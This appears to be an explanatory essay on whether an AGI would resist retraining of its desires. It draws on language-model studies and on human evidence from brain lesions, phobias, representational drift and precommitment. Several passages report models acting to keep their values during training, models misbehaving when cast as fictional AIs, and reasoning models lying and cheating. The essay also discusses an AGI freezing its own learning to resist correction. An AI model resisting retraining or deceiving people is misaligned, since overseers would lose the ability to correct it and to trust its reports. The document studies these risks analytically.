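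A model's manner can drift as well as its goals. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in models' personas, such as their tone and how they describe themselves, at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary, as programs often do to shorten long sessions, did not reliably restore the original persona. The study does not show how much its 23 models would drift in sessions they had produced themselves.

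For an AGI with frozen desires, the growing world model would serve the same role as the context. The AGI would probably be less prone to copying its own past actions, since it would choose plans by rating their consequences, but its habits might still show a similar tendency.

### What models say about their goals

Asking a model how it feels about retraining would be much easier than running any of these experiments, but the answer would be hard to interpret. A model's statements about its present goals are at least somewhat informative. At the end of their hardest test, Arike and colleagues asked each model what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. These answers matched how each model had invested.

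A model's statement about how it would respond to future retraining can't be checked against a record of its behavior, and the model may have learned what to say in training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about its constitution may memorize them without adopting the values they describe. A model that says it welcomes correction could be repeating such a document, and one that says it would resist could be drawing on the many science fiction stories about rebellious machines in its training data.

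Models' behavior is better evidence than their statements. Some language models have acted to keep their values during training without being told to, as the argument for goal-content integrity predicts. But they could have been imitating people, or fictional AIs, who defend their beliefs. In that case, their behavior would be weak evidence about an agent that had learned its desires from reward.

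### Why Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide

Byrnes objects to the comparison mainly because language models and brain-like AGI would get their abilities from different sources. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model does something skillful, it is almost entirely because a person would have written something like it in a similar situation. Pretraining directly turns what the model observes into what it does. If the next word in the training text is "sorry", the model learns to produce "sorry" there, whether or not it has any goals.

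He illustrates this with rough, partly invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A model with random weights might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof correctly. The chance might rise to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by only 300. Reward mostly selects among patterns of behavior the model has already learned from people.

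As in Byrnes's example of the ice cream queue, a brain-like AGI would copy people only if its rewards had given it a reason to. Without social drives, it could learn everything about how kind people behave and use that knowledge only to predict or manipulate them.

This affects how much reassurance people can take from a friendly chatbot. Kindness in human writing is usually sincere, so a model trained to imitate that writing mostly learns lasting kindness. Human feedback rewards kind answers whether the kindness would last or would end at the first good opportunity to betray someone, so Byrnes thinks it leaves the proportion of lasting kindness from pretraining roughly unchanged. A brain-like AGI would not have this favorable starting point unless programmers wrote a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself, which nobody yet knows how to do.

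*Teaching Claude Why* supports his account of where a language model's behavior comes from. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when safety training didn't cover a situation, Claude tended to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act like the AIs in such stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

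The objection is weaker against the CoinRun results, because those agents learned entirely from reward. It also does not remove the problem with fixed evaluators. The chatbots in the fixed-evaluator experiments had learned by imitation, but the quality of their answers fell because the search favored answers that the evaluator overrated. A planning agent with a frozen value function could have the same problem.

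Language models may become a better guide to how a brain-like AGI would behave as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and fewer from imitation. This kind of training selects for whatever works, and Byrnes links it to reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. A model that got most of its abilities from reward would be much closer to the agent Byrnes describes, so its reaction to the prospect of retraining would be better evidence of how that agent would react.

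## Evidence from human brains and human lives

People are the closest existing thing to a brain-like AGI, since on Byrnes's account they learn their values from built-in rewards. Nobody can set a person's learning rate to zero, but brain injuries sometimes disrupt the learning of values at a known age, and a phobia can keep one value almost unchanged for decades. People also make decisions about their future selves, such as signing binding contracts, and these decisions give some idea of whether they want to keep their current values.

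### Brain damage before and after moral learning

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews what happens when tumors, strokes, burst blood vessels or head injuries damage it. Such damage usually spares intelligence but often impairs judgment and conduct. One patient, EVR, was a responsible man until he was 35, when surgery for a brain tumor damaged his vmPFC on both sides. He then lost his work because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, saw his long marriage end, and had to move in with his parents. He still scored at or above normal on almost every standard test.

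EVR had 35 years of moral learning behind him. Neurologists in Iowa examined two young adults, a woman and a man, who had almost none when they were injured. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumor from the man when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well, and both had normal intelligence. But the woman stole, lied constantly and abused other people, while the man ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither expressed any guilt. Given moral dilemmas, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to do.

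Patients injured as adults can usually state moral rules and solve social problems on paper. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 of them and found that they generally didn't steal or attack anyone. Their bad decisions mostly hurt the patients themselves.

Patients injured early in life and patients injured as adults did equally badly on a gambling task in which players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid these decks and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Neither group of patients did either. Both groups therefore seem to have been similarly poor at learning from reward and punishment when they took the test. The adult-injury patients' better grasp of morality presumably came from what they had learned before the injury.

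Two patients are very few, and the man's damage was only on the right side and reached well beyond the vmPFC. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2014. *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014) reports that they tested eight people with vmPFC damage from age 16 or earlier and nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain. They compared these groups with six people whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood and 12 healthy people, using data from an earlier study.

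The participants answered yes-or-no questions about 50 imaginary situations. In some, a selfish act, such as harming an annoying boss, would break a simple moral rule. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that the early-damage group approved of these acts significantly more often than any other group. Approval was highest among those injured before age five and lower among those injured at school age. People injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people.

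Like the other groups, the early-damage group mostly approved of lying to save people from physical harm, so they did not seem indifferent to others. But they had difficulty weighing other people's welfare against their own interests. The researchers suggest that a child who grabs a toy normally learns from the other child's reaction, and perhaps a parent's, that such acts feel bad. Once a person has learned this, vmPFC damage doesn't seem to remove it.

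| | Damage in early childhood | Damage in adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Normal | Normal |
| Knowledge of social and moral rules | Poor in the two cases tested | Kept |
| Selfish acts that break a simple rule | Approves unusually often | Rarely approves |
| Harming one person to save several | Approves unusually often | Approves unusually often |
| Conduct | Often includes lying, theft and violence | Unreliable and unwise, but less often criminal |

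Other early cases fit this pattern. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., whose frontal lobes were abnormal from birth. His behavior was reckless in childhood and included car theft and fights in adolescence. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth and who had both neurological and psychiatric problems. However, doctors may notice such patients because they behave badly, so we can't use these case reports to estimate how often early damage leads to such behavior.

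This evidence gives some support to the idea that late interruption preserves values that early interruption prevents from forming. But the preservation in patients injured as adults was limited. EVR could no longer manage his life, and Schneider and Koenigs list many subtler changes in similar patients. In economic games, these patients share less money with strangers and are less likely to repay a stranger's trust. They judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people do. In dilemmas that set the horror of killing one person against the benefit of saving several, they more often choose to kill. Their values held up best in simple, familiar cases with few competing considerations to weigh.

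These injuries are only loosely comparable to a freeze because, besides stopping learning, they destroyed tissue that seems to help people compare values and feel drawn to imagined outcomes. A frozen AGI would keep its entire value function, so the adult patients' decline probably exaggerates how much an AGI would decline after a late freeze. The patients injured early in life are a better warning. An AGI that froze its desires before it had learned to care about others could not later learn to do so from reward, although, unlike the two young adults, it could still learn the moral rules as facts.

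### Choosing what used to pay

In a reversal-learning experiment, a person learns which of two options pays, and then the experimenter switches them without telling the person. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2003), in *Ventromedial Frontal Cortex Mediates Affective Shifting in Humans*, used decks of cards that won or lost play money. Patients with vmPFC damage learned the first arrangement normally. After the switch, they went back to the previously winning deck far more often than healthy people did. Patients with damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes did not have this problem.

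These patients had learned which deck paid, which they could not have done with a learning rate near zero. They seem to have had a narrower problem with overturning a value they had already learned, though this isn't settled. In a later experiment reviewed by Schneider and Koenigs, where the better deck won more often but not every time, vmPFC patients had trouble with the initial learning as well.

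Justin Reber and colleagues tested a different kind of change in 2017. Their six vmPFC patients learned to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savory food they liked equally. The patients then ate as much as they could of one food. Healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage then pressed that food's key less. The vmPFC patients pressed it as often as before, although they rated the food as less desirable and knew they would have to eat whatever they obtained.

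Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, point out a weakness in this design. The machines kept delivering food during the final test, so healthy people might have learned during the test that the key was no longer worth pressing. The patients may therefore have been inflexible in general rather than specifically impaired in acting on a changed desire. Either way, they could correctly report that they no longer wanted something much and still keep working for it. The salt-deprived rats described earlier, by contrast, changed their choice at once without any new reward. Anyone checking a frozen AGI's values by asking about them would have to allow for a similar gap between what it reported and what it did.

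The patients also differ from a frozen agent because a freeze should make preferences steadier, whereas vmPFC damage makes them less steady. Although these patients stick with a choice too long after it stops being rewarded, they are less consistent than other people when researchers ask them to choose between pairs of foods, colors or famous people. They may prefer one item to a second and the second to a third, and then choose the third over the first.

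*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest human parallel to a selective change in learning rates. The study compared 28 adults with vmPFC damage to 21 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. Most studies in this field have had fewer than ten participants with vmPFC damage. On each trial, participants chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing.

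Gueguen and colleagues then fitted a version of the update rule with two learning rates, one for results better than expected and one for results worse. Compared with both control groups, the vmPFC patients learned less from good surprises when playing for the stranger than when nobody benefited. They also learned more from bad surprises when playing for the stranger than when playing for themselves. Yet they rated their own empathy about as highly as the other groups did.

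An invented example shows why unequal learning rates matter. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With equal learning rates, the value of the better symbol settles around 0.75, which is how often it wins. If the learning rate for good surprises is 0.1 and the rate for bad surprises is 0.3, the value settles where upward and downward steps balance on average:

0.75 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.25 × 0.3 × V

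This gives V = 0.5, so the learner undervalues the better symbol no matter how many trials it gets. The worse symbol settles at 0.1 instead of 0.25.

So a partial freeze can do harm that a total one would not. If an AGI or its programmers blocked more of the increases than the decreases in its desire to help people, the desire would weaken even if helping brought the same rewards as before, whereas a total freeze would leave it unchanged.

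Brain damage can also affect one source of learning more than another. Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015), in *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, found that patients with vmPFC damage had specific difficulty learning what things are worth by watching the results of choices they had not made themselves. People pick up many of their values by seeing how things turn out for others, so such an injury could block much of this learning while they still learned from their own successes and failures.

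### Phobias as stuck values

A phobia is closer to freezing a single value, and it doesn't require brain damage. Alexander (2021), in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, starts from the idea that the brain combines raw experience with its existing beliefs, or "prior". A strong enough prior can shape an experience so thoroughly that the experience seems to confirm it. For example, someone terrified of dogs meets a friendly one, finds the encounter terrifying, and comes away with no reason to think dogs are safe.

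The update rule from the worked example on helping can show how this blocks learning. Let V be the value a person places on meeting a dog, r the raw pleasantness of a particular meeting, and w the weight of the prior in what the person actually feels. The felt experience is then wV + (1 − w)r. If the brain learns from the felt experience, the rule becomes:

V ← V + α(1 − w)(r − V)

The prior effectively multiplies the learning rate, α, by 1 − w. Suppose V starts at −0.9, each dog is mildly pleasant at 0.2, and α is 0.1. If w is 0, V rises above zero on the 17th meeting. This takes about 340 meetings if w is 0.95 and about 1,700 if w is 0.99, and V never rises above zero if w is 1.

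This simple average can slow the correction of a fear but cannot make it worse, whereas Alexander thinks trapped priors often strengthen themselves. He also suggests that strong emotion narrows the "bandwidth" of raw experience, which would raise w when the person most needs to learn.

In Byrnes's account of the fear of spiders, the learned predictor of alarm also triggers the alarm, so its prediction comes true. He calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The prediction error is then zero, so learning stops, as it would if the learning rate were zero.

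Exposure therapy tries to restart the updates. A patient may begin with a photograph, or with a dog on a lead across a park, so that the fear is mild enough for the patient to learn from the harmless result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* describes a treatment given to 605 German patients with severe anxiety disorders. They spent four sessions with a therapist drawing up a personal plan around the beliefs that caused their anxiety. They then had eight sessions of exposure, with exercises to do alone in between, and two follow-up sessions.

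Fears that fade in therapy can return after some time or in a new setting, so many researchers think that exposure therapy leaves the old fear intact and adds a competing memory of safety. If they are right, a single number that moves up or down is too simple a model of at least some human values. A value that seems to have changed may only be suppressed and could return.

Phobias show that a brain can keep one value nearly fixed while it learns normally about everything else, including facts that ought to undermine the value. People with a spider phobia often know that garden spiders are harmless, yet the fear remains. They haven't chosen to keep it, and many want to be rid of it. A freeze would be a similar nuisance for an AGI that disliked one of its own desires, because it would preserve that desire too.

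### A fixed readout of a changing brain

Even an undamaged brain may not be able to keep a value just by leaving the relevant connections alone. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded the same neurons for weeks in mice running a virtual maze they had already learned, where a cue near the start told them whether to turn left or right. The mice kept performing well, but the neurons active at a given point in the maze changed. A neuron that had signaled one part of the route might later fall silent or become active at a different point. Neuroscientists call this slow turnover representational drift.

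When different neurons come to represent a thought, any part of the brain that has to read their signals faces a problem. Suppose 100 neurons represent the thought of a person in distress, and all of them feed equally into a circuit that rates the thought as bad. If 2% of those remaining stop representing the thought each week and other neurons take over, a circuit with fixed connections will receive only 35% of the original signal after a year. The thought would then seem much less bad, even though the concept was intact.

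In *Stable Task Information from an Unstable Neural Population* (2020), Michael Rule and colleagues used the recordings from Driscoll's mice to examine how serious this is. They found that drift disrupted a fixed readout much less than random changes would have, because some of the drift didn't affect the information being read. But the rest steadily degraded the readout. They calculated that modest, continual adjustment, within what real synapses can manage, would be enough to compensate for the drift.

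That adjustment may not need any reward. In *Self-Healing Codes* (2022), Rule and Timothy O'Leary modeled neurons that read a drifting signal and receive no outside information about their mistakes. In the example above, the neurons that join each week are active at the same time as the 98 that still represent the thought. A reading neuron that strengthens its connections to whatever is active alongside its familiar inputs can therefore pick up the new ones before it loses too many of the old. The model also needs a mechanism that keeps each neuron's overall activity steady. It works if drift is gradual and many neurons carry the signal redundantly.

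The mouse experiments concern places and movements, and nobody knows whether the brain's signals of value drift in the same way or at the same speed. Software also has an advantage over tissue, because stored numbers don't drift on their own. But a frozen AGI's world model would still be learning, so a learning rate of zero for its desires could slowly disconnect them from the things they used to be about. To keep a desire, the AGI might have to keep adjusting the connections that carry it, while blocking the adjustments that come from reward. The self-healing method also depends on gradual change, so an ontological crisis that replaced most of the old concept at once would leave too few familiar inputs to guide the repair.

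### Whether people foresee changes in their values

An agent has a reason to prevent a change only if it expects it. In *The End of History Illusion*, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) found that people underestimate how much they will change. Their studies involved more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their values, tastes or personalities had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, those looking back reported more change than those looking ahead predicted. Thirty-year-olds, for instance, expected less change by 40 than 40-year-olds reported since 30.

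The illusion also seemed to affect what people would pay. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform that week.

This research relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a survey that had tested one group of Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the measured change was close to what people remembered. They had no such check for values. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a smaller gap between remembered past change and predicted future change in Japan than in the United States. Americans also viewed their past more negatively. Part of the effect may therefore reflect the stories that people in some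 cultures tell about how much they have improved.

The predictions may also be more sensible than they look, because people may know that they will change but not in which direction. Suppose someone rates the importance of success at 4, and in ten years the rating is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5. The rating will change by two thirds of a point on average, but the best single guess about it is still 4. A careful forecaster asked for that rating would therefore seem to predict no change.

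Under either reading, the fact that people are often content to let their desires change is weaker evidence against the instrumental argument than Byrnes suggests. Someone who doesn't expect a change, or can't say what it will be, has nothing specific to resist, whereas an AGI that could inspect its own learning might foresee a specific change that it could resist.

Studies that follow people over time find that their values usually change slowly. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont and colleagues, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. Those who cared more than others about a given value at the start mostly still did at the end. This could mean that adult values resist new experience, or that most adults have few experiences that would change them.

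Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) found support for the second explanation in *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. They followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new surroundings soon after they arrived, apparently because they had chosen those surroundings to fit their values. Clear signs of values adapting to the new setting appeared mainly among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. People thus protect their values to some extent by choosing where to spend their time, much as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes, though most of them probably don't do it on purpose. The migrants chose a move that was likely to change them, but they may have accepted the change for the sake of a better job rather than wanted it.

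### Binding a later self

Some people do act deliberately against what they expect to want later. Economists call this precommitment, and Parfit's young Russian is an extreme example. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a milder kind in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that would pay back their deposits after six months if a urine test showed no nicotine, and would otherwise give the money to charity. About 11% signed up. The smokers who were offered the account, including those who turned it down, were about three percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test, and a surprise test at 12 months showed that the effect had lasted.

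So a minority of people will pay to restrain their later selves, and it helps somewhat. But the contract differs from a freeze because it acts on behavior rather than desire. A smoker who signs will still want cigarettes next week, and is betting that the threatened loss will outweigh the craving. Many who sign would be delighted to lose the craving, which would mean changing what they want. They are resisting the desire to smoke because they also want to quit, and a total freeze would preserve both desires.

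Precommitment in psychiatry comes closer to protecting values from change. People with bipolar disorder can write a self-binding directive while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed the written views of 565 people with the condition, 82% of whom favored such directives. Most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. They objected to their new wishes because the illness produced them, whereas very few people object in this way to the wishes they acquire by growing up. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, and some who approved of directives might not sign one.

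Experiments on personal identity support a similar conclusion. In *Personal Change and the Continuity of the Self*, Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels (2017) asked people to imagine changes in themselves. People thought they would remain more fully the same person after an improvement than after a decline or an unspecified change. A decline seemed less disruptive to those who had expected to get worse. Participants were judging whether they would still be themselves, not deciding whether to prevent a change, but the results suggest that many of them count some development as part of who they are.

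On this evidence, people generally resist changes in their values only when the change looks like a decline or comes from a process they distrust, such as addiction, mania or brainwashing. This differs from the simplest version of the instrumental argument, in which any change to a final goal is a loss. But it doesn't refute the argument, because people use their present values to decide what counts as a decline. An AGI that wanted to flatter its users could see learning to be honest with them as a decline, and distrust the reward function that was teaching it honesty.

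Such an AGI would lack the basis that people with bipolar disorder have for their distrust. Many of these people have recovered from several episodes, so they have seen what they wanted during an episode and what came of it, and can judge both states from experience. An AGI that stopped its updates at the first opportunity would be judging further learning without having experienced its effects. It could get something like the patients' experience by letting a copy of itself keep learning and then asking the copy what it had come to want and why, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
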